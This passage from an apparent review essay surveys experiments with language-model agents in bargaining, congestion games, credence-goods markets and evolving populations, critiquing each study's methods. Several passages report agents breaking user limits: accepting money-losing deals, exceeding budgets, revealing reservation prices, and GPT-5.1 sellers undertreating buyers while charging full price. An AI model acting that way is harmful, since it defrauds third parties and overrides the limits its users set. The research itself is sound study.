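The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, and their terms yielded 95.4% of the best joint profit before discounting. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and discounting reduced that share to 66.2%. The loss from delay ranged from 21 to 34 percentage points, depending on the discount factors.

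The flagship models found better terms than the baseline models but took longer to agree on them, so they did no better on discounted profit, which the agents were instructed to maximise. Liang and Xu's conclusion that more capable models create more value holds if profit is not discounted for delay. Individual models differed much more than tiers did. After discounting, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, kept 79.3% of the best joint profit, GPT-5.2 kept 76.9%, and Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept 50.8%.

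Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test rather than an estimate of what firms would lose, because a round between two language models takes seconds. The figures would be more realistic if a manager had to approve every offer.

### Why the agents took so long

The opening offers explain part of the delay. Buyers who made the first offer asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, both close to the best quantities. Sellers who went first proposed an average of 60.5 units, which was about halfway between the two best quantities and suited neither level of demand.

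The prompt may also have contributed to the delay. For both agents, it included the statement that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder. An agent that believes this has a reason to reject an offer, because it then makes the next proposal. Taken literally, the statement is also false for some of the discount factors in the experiment. An impatient buyer who makes the first offer to a patient seller, for example, should get about 16%. Repeating the experiment without this statement would show how much of the delay it caused.

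The agents took some account of the cost of waiting. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompt, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds. Giving GPT-5.2 more reasoning effort shortened its negotiations without changing how it divided the profit.

### Contracts that lose money

The prompts told agents not to accept a deal with a negative expected profit, but 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's ended in one. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model that uses extended reasoning. Reasoning probably helps, but the two models without it are also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of model age.

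In 109 of the 138 errors, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. Buyers have the harder calculation because they must allow for unsold stock, whereas a seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30. Suppose a low-demand buyer pays $2,700 for 60 units. If it assumes that it will sell them all, it expects revenue of $3,600 and a profit of $900. But it will really sell about 40, for about $2,400, and lose about $300.

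This failure is easy to prevent, since a short program can calculate both profits before either agent signs. Liang and Xu recommend this check for weaker models, though the check would not make an agent faster or get it a better share of the profit.

### Model, provider and prompt

Liang and Xu also tried to separate the effects of a model's capability, its provider and its prompt on how the two sides divided the profit. The next table gives the buyer's share when each model bargained with itself.

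| Provider | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 37.9% | 41.9% | 39.8% |
| Google | 53.9% | 51.4% | 44.3% |
| Alibaba | 91.4% | 66.8% | 52.7% |

When a model bargains against itself, a high buyer score can come from strong buying or weak selling. Qwen3-Max got 91.4% as a buyer against itself, but only about 60% against GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. As a seller, it kept 33.6% against GPT-5.2 and 21.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. Much of its self-play result therefore comes from weak selling, and a firm that chose it as a purchasing agent because of the 91.4% would overestimate how well it buys from stronger sellers.

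Among OpenAI's models, the more capable one got the better deal as both buyer and seller. GPT-5-mini got 35.2% when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. Across providers, capability was a poor predictor of which model got more. "Provider" may be too broad a category, though, because Alibaba's three models differ by 39 points, and its baseline model is close to Google's models.

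The discount factors in the prompt had a large effect on the buyer's share, which averaged 40.2% when the buyer was much less patient than the seller and 70.9% when the buyer was much more patient. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in this share, but their calculation explains only about 15% of the total variation and leaves out the provider.

A user can give an agent a discount factor that differs from the true one, so Liang and Xu treat the prompted factor as a setting to optimise. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt gave 0.9. The theory predicts this, because a higher factor means more patience, and a more patient bargainer gets a larger share. When the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine did better as buyers if the prompt gave a lower factor, which the theory does not predict.

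These gains are hard to rely on for two reasons. The prompt gave the other agent the same discount factor as a fact, whereas a real supplier has no reason to believe a buyer's claim to be patient. Liang and Xu also ran 15 negotiations per setting and calculated the average gain from the best of three settings in each condition, chosen after they saw the results, so some of the gain is luck.

### Opening offers and splitting the difference

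Earlier experiments found that language models tend to split the difference between offers. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced the test platform NegotiationArena and used it to study GPT-4 in games about sales and dividing money. When GPT-4 played both buyer and seller, each new offer tended to be close to the average of the previous two.

If both sides always split the difference, the first two offers determine the price. Suppose the seller asks 70 and the buyer offers 40. The next offers are 55, 47.5 and 51.25, and they approach (70 + 2 × 40)/3 = 50. A seller who opens at 85 instead gets 55, as long as the buyer still answers with 40. An agent that always splits the difference can therefore be exploited with an extreme opening offer.

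Bianchi and colleagues also report anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first number mentioned. The seller's first price and the final price had a rank correlation of 0.716 over 100 games. However, they drew the seller's cost at random between 20 and 40 for each game. A seller with higher costs has good reason to ask for more and to hold out for more, so some correlation would exist even without anchoring. Randomising the first price while keeping the cost fixed would be a better test.

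Bianchi and colleagues also found that GPT-4, playing a buyer whose goal was to pay as little as possible, sometimes answered the seller's first price with a higher one. It did so 41% of the time when the buyer valued the object at ten times the seller's cost, compared with 11% with ordinary values. They suspect that GPT-4 believed it had to meet the seller in the middle even when the seller's price was already a bargain.

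Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four small OpenAI models with people. (This is a different team from the Shah and colleagues who ran the auction experiments.) They used the house sale described above, with reservation prices of $225,000 and $235,000 and a public asking price of $240,000. Each model bargained with itself 100 times in natural language and also played a version that allowed only numerical offers. The data on human pairs came from an earlier study.

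The median human pair settled at $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's reservation prices. The median price was $225,000 for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, which left the seller no gain. It was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. All the models except GPT-4o-mini often revealed the seller's reservation price early, against instructions, which may help explain why the buyers did so well. The results hardly changed when the agents could exchange only numbers.

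The evidence on opening offers and concessions is weaker. *LLM Rationalis?* fits each side's offers to the curve y = d + b tanh(ax − c), where x is the turn, and uses d as the side's "anchor". The anchors were $225,000 for all four models as buyers, against $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers. But d is the centre of the curve, not the first offer. If the human figures were opening offers, the typical buyer would start above the typical seller, which would make little sense.

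A second measure, based on the parameter a, describes whether a side made its concessions in a short burst or spread them out. On a scale where 1 means a very short burst, human buyers scored 0.64 and model buyers 0.01 to 0.39, so the models conceded more steadily. Human sellers scored 0.72 and model sellers 0.56 to 0.74. The negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average, so each curve's four parameters are estimated from very few offers and are much less reliable than the settlement prices.

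The researchers also varied each side's bargaining power by giving it better or worse alternatives and more or less time pressure. When GPT-4o-mini had details about the house and the local market, it settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. With the same details, o4-mini's sellers got $226,300 from a strong position and $235,000 from a weak one, although a stronger position should lead to a higher price. All these prices lie within the range that both sides could accept, so checking for unacceptable deals would not detect the problem.

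The paper tested only four small models from one company, which is too narrow a sample to support its claim that better models do not negotiate better. Liang and Xu's comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini suggests the opposite.

### What a weaker agent costs its user

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a user loses when the other side has the better agent. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, bargained over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price.

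DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model. Weaker buyers paid it 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less from it, than when it played both sides. GPT-3.5 was the worst seller. These figures come from the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the figures mostly describe real estate.

A price cut reduces a seller's profit by a larger percentage than its revenue. If an item costs the seller $70 and normally sells for $100, a 14% price cut removes almost half the profit. Total profit also depends on how many deals the seller closes. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin per sale but closed too few sales to earn the highest total profit. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, which involved real goods, more capable agents likewise got better prices.

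Some models broke their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. GPT-3.5's rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. The stronger models broke the limits less often, though o3 still overspent in 2.7% of cases. The experiment included budgets too low for any acceptable deal, to test whether agents would walk away. Some weaker buyers kept asking for a lower price until the 30-round limit instead of walking away.

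When given large budgets, several buyers paid more than the public retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it. Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by almost nine percentage points. This gap exaggerates how much less they bargained, because a buyer with a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. That doesn't explain why some buyers paid more than the retail price, so users have good reason not to tell their agent how much they could afford.

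### Equal totals from different conduct

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and purpose-built Bayesian agents, which estimate other players' values from the offers those players accept and reject. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued green chips at $0.50, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Each player proposed three trades, and the human players received their gains in cash. The benchmark was the largest total gain that a planner who knew all the values could achieve without making anyone worse off. Because this is a ceiling, not an equilibrium, even perfectly rational players should fall short of it.

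With three colours, people achieved 59% of the ceiling and GPT-4o 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45% across the versions of the game, and the Bayesian agents 74% to 80%. Despite their similar scores, people and GPT-4o traded very differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it requested, sometimes at a loss, and the other GPT-4o agents readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave. The others often refused, but the gains from accepted trades offset the refusals.

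The total doesn't show whether an agent gives too much away. Suppose a player who values blue chips at $0.40 gives two of them for one green chip, and the other player values blue chips at $0.90. The first loses $0.30 and the second gains $1.30, so the total rises by $1.00. Each group had only one kind of player, so what one GPT-4o agent gave away went to another GPT-4o agent. GPT-4o might do much worse against a Bayesian agent, but Qian and colleagues did not run mixed groups. They also tried o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could not reliably propose valid trades.

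### What an even split shows

An agent that divides a gain equally may have failed to work out its bargaining position, may be following a fairness norm, or may have learned in training to be agreeable. It may also be acting in its own interest, if it expects the other side to reject a smaller share.

Many experiments cannot distinguish these explanations because an even split is close to the rational one. With equal discount factors of 0.9, the alternating-offers solution is 52.6% to 47.4%. Unequal patience gives a clearer test. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13% when it is much less patient than the seller and about 91% when it is much more patient. Buyers averaged 40.2% and 70.9%, much closer to half than the equilibrium shares. The agents responded to patience in the right direction but too weakly, which is still consistent with several of the explanations.

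Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, used a game that distinguishes seeking equal payoffs from simply splitting each good in half. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. Each agent gets 150 if they halve both goods and 200 if each takes all of the good it prefers. The second division is just as equal and gives both agents a third more, so a fair-minded agent that understands the game should never choose to halve both goods.

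In unstructured conversations, the agreements of two Llama models averaged 75% and 76% of the best total, almost exactly what halving yields. With a fixed format for offers, the averages were 76% to 84%. These results suggest halving, but different uneven splits can produce the same average. The experiment was also small, with 30 negotiations per condition, and the program that read the conversations missed at least two agreements.

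An agent with a fairness norm should reject a bad offer even if it loses by doing so, while an agreeable agent should accept it. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4. In the standard ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses, GPT-4 accepted almost every positive offer. When they added an earlier round of offers, it was less likely to accept smaller final offers, although refusing still meant getting nothing.

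GPT-4's refusal looks like a fairness norm, but the models in these experiments also had trouble identifying when a game ended, so GPT-4 may have been playing as if another round would follow. Its good performance in the standard version may come from memorization, since its output sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name.

GPT-4 also responded to tone. Opponents who pretended to be desperate raised their own payoffs by up to 20%, which fits agreeableness better than a rule of splitting equally. But politeness in conversation can't fully explain the differences between providers, because they persisted when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers.

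A better experiment would combine the two-good game with unequal patience and replace one agent with a program. In one version, the experimenters would truthfully tell the agent that the program accepts any offer that leaves it better off. An agent that had offered equal shares only to avoid rejection should then ask for more, while one with a fairness norm should not. In another version, the program would make fixed final offers in either a friendly or a hostile tone, after the agent had shown that it knew a refusal would end the game. Testing the same model before and after the training that turns it into a helpful assistant would show whether that training causes the concessions.

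## How consistent individuals can form an inconsistent or wasteful population

The experiments so far judge how well agents choose, bid or bargain, either one at a time or in small groups. When many agents shop in one market or share one service, the combined result can be poor even if every agent's choices are consistent. If agents have different tastes, their total demand can be one that no single consistent chooser would produce. Each agent can also pursue a gain that causes a larger loss to the others. And agents that run on the same model can all make the same choice when they would be better off making different choices from one another. A GARP test on a group's total purchases checks only for the first problem, so measuring the losses from the other two requires a different kind of experiment.

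### Consistent shoppers with inconsistent totals

Suppose consumers A and B each have 10 to spend on two goods, and prices change between two shopping trips.

| | Prices 1 and 2 | Prices 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A buys | (0,5) | (3,4) |
| B buys | (4,3) | (5,0) |
| Total | (4,8) | (8,4) |

A's choices satisfy GARP. On the second trip A could have bought (0,5) again for 5 and chose (3,4) instead, but on the first trip (3,4) would have cost 11, which A could not afford, so A never turned it down. B's choices do too, because (4,3) would have cost 11 on the second trip. But their combined purchases are exactly those of the inconsistent chooser in the first GARP example, whose CCEI was 0.8. Someone who saw only the totals and took them for one shopper's purchases would conclude that the shopper was irrational.

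The totals contradict each other because the price change makes A richer and B poorer in real terms. A mostly buys the second good, which becomes cheaper, so A can afford some of the first good too. B likes the first good best, and when its price doubles, B gives up the second good to keep buying it. Both therefore buy more of the good that became more expensive.

In the early 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that individual rationality places few restrictions on a population's excess demand, which is what people want to buy minus what they already own. According to *Beyond the Mean* (Maes and Malhotra, 2024), there are only two. The total value of excess demand at current prices must be zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell, and excess demand must stay the same if all prices double. Apart from some technical conditions,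 any pattern that meets these restrictions could come from a population of perfectly rational people.

The theorem allows people to differ in any way at all, so it shows what is possible and does not predict that real markets are erratic. It also applies only to totals and averages. Maes and Malhotra show that an analyst who also knows the variance of purchases can test a population for rationality. With two goods, a rational consumer who buys q units at price p with income y must satisfy

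∂q/∂p + q · ∂q/∂y ≤ 0

In words, if the consumer receives enough extra income to make up for a price rise, it won't buy more of the good. The second term equals half the rate at which q² changes with income. Averaging over the population gives

∂(average of q)/∂p + ½ · ∂(average of q²)/∂y ≤ 0

The average of q² is the squared mean plus the variance, so the mean and variance are enough to find a violation. A simulation records every agent's purchases, so researchers can test the individuals and the total separately.

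### When a group behaves like one consumer

Economists often replace a population with a representative consumer, an imaginary person whose purchases equal the group's total. Chambers and Echenique (2022) note in *Empirical Welfare Economics* that known results rule out such a consumer unless the distribution of income is severely restricted.

The economist William Gorman identified one exception, a population in which everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way. Consumer i's purchases then have the form aᵢ(p) + b(p)yᵢ, where p is the set of prices, yᵢ is the consumer's income and b(p) is the same for everyone. Total purchases are the sum of the aᵢ(p) plus b(p) times total income, so they don't depend on how income is distributed.

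If tastes differ more than that, the distribution of income matters. Suppose A always spends 20% of its money on the first good and B always spends 80%. With 10 each, they always spend half their combined money on each good, which is consistent. But if A has all 20 at the first prices and B has all 20 at the second, their totals are again the inconsistent (4,8) and (8,4). Chambers and Echenique also show that an analyst who is free to choose the income distribution can find a representative consumer for almost any rational population, so finding one this way proves little.

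Even when a population's combined choices are consistent, they can be a poor guide to its members' welfare. Maes and Malhotra cite earlier work showing that a representative consumer may prefer a change that every actual consumer would oppose.

A population-level version of the earlier budget experiments would give many agents the same series of prices but different roles and incomes, and compute the CCEI of their total purchases. If the agents had identical budgets and made identical choices, the total would be a multiple of one agent's purchases and exactly as consistent as that agent. Uniform demand, a concern in the shopping experiments, therefore prevents aggregation from adding inconsistency. Giving each agent its owner's tastes would make demand more varied but could make the total inconsistent.

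### Erratic shoppers with an orderly average

Conversely, the economist Gary Becker argued in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that budget limits alone can make the average purchases of irrational people look sensible. When a good becomes more expensive, people can afford less of it, so even people who choose at random will buy less on average.

Suppose each member of a large crowd has 20 to spend on two goods and picks a random point on the budget line. On average, they spend half their money on each good, so they buy an average of (10,5) at prices 1 and 2, and (5,10) at prices 2 and 1. Spending half on each good always satisfies GARP, so the crowd's averages satisfy it on any number of budgets. Yet almost all the individuals who chose at random in Chen and colleagues' simulation violated it.

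A simulated market in which demand falls as prices rise is therefore weak evidence that its agents are rational. The trading experiments described later have the same problem, because traders that bid at random can also produce sensible prices.

### Ten agents and five places

A population can also waste resources without being inconsistent. Suppose ten agents share a service with five places, and each decides independently whether to request one. If more than five request a place, the service overloads and serves nobody. When each agent flips a fair coin, the service overloads 38% of the time, and the agents use 2.5 places on average. Ten agents that always make the same decision use none, because either they all request a place and overload the service, or none of them requests one. Agents that took turns would use all five.

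Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for how correlated decisions affect the variance of the number of requests. If each of N agents requests a place with probability p, and any two agents' decisions have correlation ρ, the variance is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. For ten agents with p = 0.5, it is 2.5 if they decide independently and 25 if they always decide alike. Large swings in the number of requests above and below capacity cause both overloads and empty places.

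This situation is a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1994. Mori and Johnson used it to test groups of three or four language-model agents in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the group size and the capacity, saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds, and could not communicate. An agent scored +1 if it requested a place when there was no overload or held back when there was, and −1 otherwise. Mori and Johnson instructed agents to maximise their own score and gave most personalities a short description, such as cautious or optimistic.

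The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all six. In the baseline, each of the N agents requests a place with probability C/N, where C is the capacity, so average demand equals capacity.

| Group | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| **Four agents, two places** | |
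| Larger models | 72.5% |
| Smaller models | 53.8% |
| Random requests (probability 1/2) | 31.3% |
| **Three agents, one place** | |
| All optimists | 89.0% |
| All trend followers | 81.0% |
| All contrarians | 70.0% |
| All risk-averse | 25.0% |
| Random requests (probability 1/3) | 25.9% |

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models can coordinate worse because they reason alike and therefore act together, but their figures better fit a simpler explanation, that most agents requested a place too often. With four agents and two places, an overload requires at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means an average of at least about 2.2 requests per round. If average demand had matched capacity, correlated decisions alone could not have produced that overload rate.

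The groups with a single personality also show little sign of synchronised decisions. The optimists scored about 2.98 on Mori and Johnson's diversity measure, which is 3 when three agents' decisions are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. Three agents that each independently requested the only place 80% of the time would overload it in about 90% of rounds. The optimists' problem was therefore that they all tended to request it in almost every round, whatever had happened before.

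### What the congestion game rewards

The random baseline is a sensible standard for someone running the service, but the scoring rule rewards different behavior. In a group of four with two places, requesting a place wins if at most one of the other three agents requests one, and holding back wins if all three request one. If all four agents request a place with the same probability, the two choices are equally likely to win when that probability is about 0.65. This is an equilibrium, and it overloads the service in 57% of rounds, slightly more often than the smaller models did.

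In one equilibrium, three agents request a place every round, the fourth never does, and the service always overloads. If one of the three held back, the overload would end, but the rule would then penalise that agent for not making a request. It loses either way, so it has no reason to change. A high overload rate is therefore not evidence that any single agent failed to pursue its own score.

Private gain and collective benefit conflict here even without any similarity between models. When all four agents request a place with a probability of 0.5, an average of 1.25 agents win per round. At the equilibrium probability of 0.65, the average falls to 1.11. The experiment can't show how much of the agents' overload came from this incentive rather than from shared habits. Repeating it with a score that penalises each agent for the total overload would help separate the two causes.

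The comparison between larger and smaller models is also weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that model size, personalities and the method of adding randomness varied together across the 43 runs, and they report no margins of error for the two overload rates.

Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. They put 19 of the 20 agents from their large-model runs with groups of four into a cluster whose members made requests during overloads in an average of only 20.6% of rounds. An overload rate of 72.5% in such groups would require an average of at least 54%. Unless the two figures come from different runs, at least one must be wrong.

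### Capacity per agent

Johnson (March 2026) studied the role of capacity more systematically in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. He used seven agents running on six very small models of 124 to 410 million parameters, including versions of GPT-2. He varied capacity from one place to six and ran 500 rounds with each of 20 random starting points.

These agents did not reason about the game. Each model received a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next number. A program used the model's probabilities to calculate the chance p_LLM that demand would stay within capacity. It then had the agent request a place with probability

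d · p_LLM + (1 − d)(1 − p_LLM)

where d is the agent's disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite. In some versions, a learning rule changed d over time, and in one version the agents also formed groups with similar dispositions.

The results depended on C/N, the number of places per agent. When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, agents that requested a place at random with probability C/N caused the fewest overloads, and identical models with a learning rule caused the most. When there were more places, diverse models that learned caused almost no overloads. Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents. Letting agents form groups reduced overloads when places were scarce, by 11.9 percentage points with two places, but slightly increased them when places were plentiful.

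When places were plentiful, the agents that formed groups succeeded partly by leaving some unused. Their demand stayed at around three or four requests even when five or six places were available. Random requests matched to capacity fill more of the places but are more likely to cause an overload. With six places for seven agents, for example, all seven request one about 34% of the time. To choose between these systems, a firm would need to know the relative costs of an overload and an empty place.

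Johnson also reports that some agents profited while the system as a whole failed. When there was only one place, the system in which agents formed groups overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, but the agents that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Holding back during an overload counts as a win, and no agent can win by using the place in those rounds, so at least nine tenths of these agents' wins came from correctly holding back.

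Neither congestion study establishes that greater intelligence makes groups do worse. Johnson varied the mix of models, the learning rule and the formation of groups but did not give the agents more capable models. His evidence about capability comes from Mori and Johnson's comparison, which has uncontrolled differences. The best-supported result is that a simple random rule can beat language-model agents when places are scarce and the agents cannot communicate, but someone has to set the rule's probability to match the capacity and the number of agents.

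### Sellers who know more than their buyers

All the agents in a congestion game have the same information, but in markets for credence goods, such as medical treatment or car repairs, sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, March 2026) reports simulations of these markets. The four sellers and four buyers all ran on GPT-5.1, which is now well behind the leading models.

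Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it is worth 10. A big treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a small one costs 2 and solves only small problems. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and buyers either choose a seller or stay out of the market and receive 1.6. The chosen seller then learns which problem the buyer has. Without further rules, the seller can provide the small treatment and charge for the big one.

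A seller who does this to a buyer with a big problem saves 4, but the buyer loses 10. Standard theory predicts that selfish sellers will always do so and that buyers will expect it. Since the small treatment works half the time, buyers expect an average benefit of 5, and the highest whole-number price they will pay is 3. Competition brings the price down to 3, so each buyer earns 2 and each seller earns 1 on average. The market as a whole earns 12, half of the 24 it would earn with honest treatment, even though every participant plays a best response.

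When the agents met only once and no rules constrained the sellers, the result was worse than the theory predicts. Sellers with no stated goal asked an average of 8 for the big treatment, and those told to maximise their own payoff asked 7. Almost all buyers stayed out of the market, and they were right to, because they could expect to lose money at these prices. The sellers seem to have priced badly, since they earned nothing and a lower price might have attracted customers. The breakdown is therefore not an example of rational individuals producing a bad result.

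A liability rule that forced sellers to solve the problem brought every buyer into the market. Instructing sellers to maximise the combined payoff of buyers and sellers brought in all or nearly all buyers, but these sellers charged so little that they lost money.

### Recovery without honesty

Erlei and Meub then ran 15 simulated markets per condition, each with eight agents that interacted over 16 rounds. Sellers cut their prices in the first few rounds, and most buyers entered. But fraud continued unless the prompt told sellers to care about buyers. The table compares these markets with data on people that Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published in 2011. In this version, buyers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

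| | Buyers who traded | Buyers per active seller | Price paid | Big problems undertreated | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 1.5 | 5.35 | 73% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 77% | 3.0 | 4.66 | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67% | 3.2 | 3.95 | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% | 3.9 | 4.37 | 2% | 89% |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 100% | 3.5 | 3.43 | 6% | 87% |

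Efficiency here is the gain over everyone staying out, as a share of the largest possible gain. The figures for people and agents are not directly comparable, because human sellers also received 1.6 when they had no customers, which raised the baseline for measuring their gains. Removing these payments and applying the agents' formula gives a human efficiency of roughly 25%. The agents with no stated goal still did better, but by about 21 percentage points instead of 34.

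Trade was much more concentrated among the agents. In a typical round, the active sellers had about three buyers each, compared with 1.5 in the human markets. Buyers that all look for the lowest price will choose the same seller, which is sensible for each buyer if the sellers are equally dishonest. The measure covers one round at a time, so it doesn't show that the same seller dominated all 16 rounds.

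The buyers paid too little attention to how prices affected sellers' incentives. In a version where sellers had to charge for the treatment they provided, a seller earning more on the small treatment had a reason to provide it every time, but buyers still entered when prices were low enough. When sellers had no stated goal, the market achieved only 9% of the possible gain.

Letting buyers recognise individual sellers raised efficiency from 47% to 78% when the prompt gave sellers no goal, but lowered it from 50% to 19% when the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff. In the second case, buyers kept returning even though they would have earned more by staying out. These results come from one model, so they don't show how a market with several models would behave. They suggest that a reputation system designed for people needs testing with the particular agents that will use it.

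### Selection in favour of selfish agents

Sellers run by GPT-5.1 behaved much better when the prompt asked them to care about others, but a user may not want an agent that gives money away. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when users copy the agents that earn the most. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

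The researchers instructed each model to write both collective and selfish strategies. The model described each strategy in words, then turned it into a computer program. The programs played the games, which avoided querying a model in every round. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game.

In the public goods game, each player can keep 1 or contribute it to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among the group. In the collective risk game, everybody receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows if enough of them show restraint. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, the stock never recovers. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

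The simulated population had 512 users. After a few games, each user i compared its payoff πᵢ with the payoff πⱼ of a random other user, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

A user whose payoff is 0.1 lower than another user's copies that user with a probability of about 52%, so selection is weak. A small amount of random change kept other combinations in the population. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table shows averages for the last 100 generations, with welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

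| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish users dominated all three games in groups of 64, and welfare collapsed. Small groups did better partly because chance sometimes brings several cooperative agents together. If 40% of users are collective, a collective user in a group of four has a 6.4% chance that all three others are collective too. In a group of 64, the chance is practically zero. All-collective groups earn high payoffs, and other users then copy their choice.

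Larger groups also weaken the incentive to contribute. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 always gains the group 2, but the contributor gets back half of the contribution in a group of four and only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Part of the collapse therefore follows from the payoffs and would occur with any self-interested players.

When selfish strategies from the same model played each other in the public goods game, Gemini's cooperated often enough to achieve good welfare, while GPT's produced almost the worst possible result. But in the mixed population with groups of 64, selfish GPT agents ended up with 65% of users and selfish Gemini agents with only 16%. A developer who makes an agent more considerate could therefore lose users to a less considerate rival.

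Willis and colleagues present these outcomes as risks rather than forecasts. The users in their experiment copy others based only on payoffs, have no loyalty to a provider and pay nothing to switch. The agents can't communicate, build reputations or punish anyone, which are ways people often sustain cooperation. Within those limits, the experiment clearly shows private gain at others' expense, since the selfish agents did what their users had asked.

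### A town where money stopped moving

In September 2026, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun simulated a less abstract population in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, with 100 agents in part of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents could work and shop, and some could run businesses. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B and lasted two simulated weeks. A ledger tracked all the money, so the researchers could follow a change in demand through the economy.

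When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue was 4.62 times as high, but wages hardly differed. Business owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices at either arrival rate. In another experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and almost two weeks later they still held 96.7% of the money.

The agents' reluctance to spend could reduce other agents' income, but it is not clear that they behaved irrationally. Regmi and colleagues did not assign values to the goods, so we can't calculate how much the agents would have gained by spending more, or how efficient the town was. They also acknowledge that the simulation's design partly explains the unchanging prices. The agents spent 3% to 4% of the grant, which they contrast with estimates of 20% to 50% for human households, but some of the human evidence covers months, while the agents' figure covers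 two weeks.

Results about a simulated population can depend heavily on which model runs it. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b in nine matched pairs of runs of the town, median wealth fell by 22.9%, and many more agents moved up or down the wealth ranking. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though they tested this in only six pairs.

Agents' wealth rankings also changed more in longer simulations. After two weeks, the rankings had a correlation of 0.964 with the starting rankings, which suggests that the distribution of wealth had barely changed. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and to 0.752 after 26 weeks, though only one run lasted that long.

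## Repeated pricing experiments between rival sellers

In the congestion and public goods games, agents that pursued their own gain often reduced the group's earnings. Rival sellers, by contrast, can all earn more if none of them undercuts the others, but buyers, who take no part in the game, then pay more. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models that set prices independently end up avoiding undercutting.

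### The pricing game

Most of these experiments use a market that the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors simulated in 2020 to test an older kind of learning program. Each seller has one product, which costs 1 to make. In every period the sellers set their prices at the same time, and then each one sees all the prices and its own sales and profit. They have no other way to communicate, and they don't know how demand depends on prices. With two sellers and 100 customers, the number who buy from seller 1 is

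q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

This is the softmax formula again, and the 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing.

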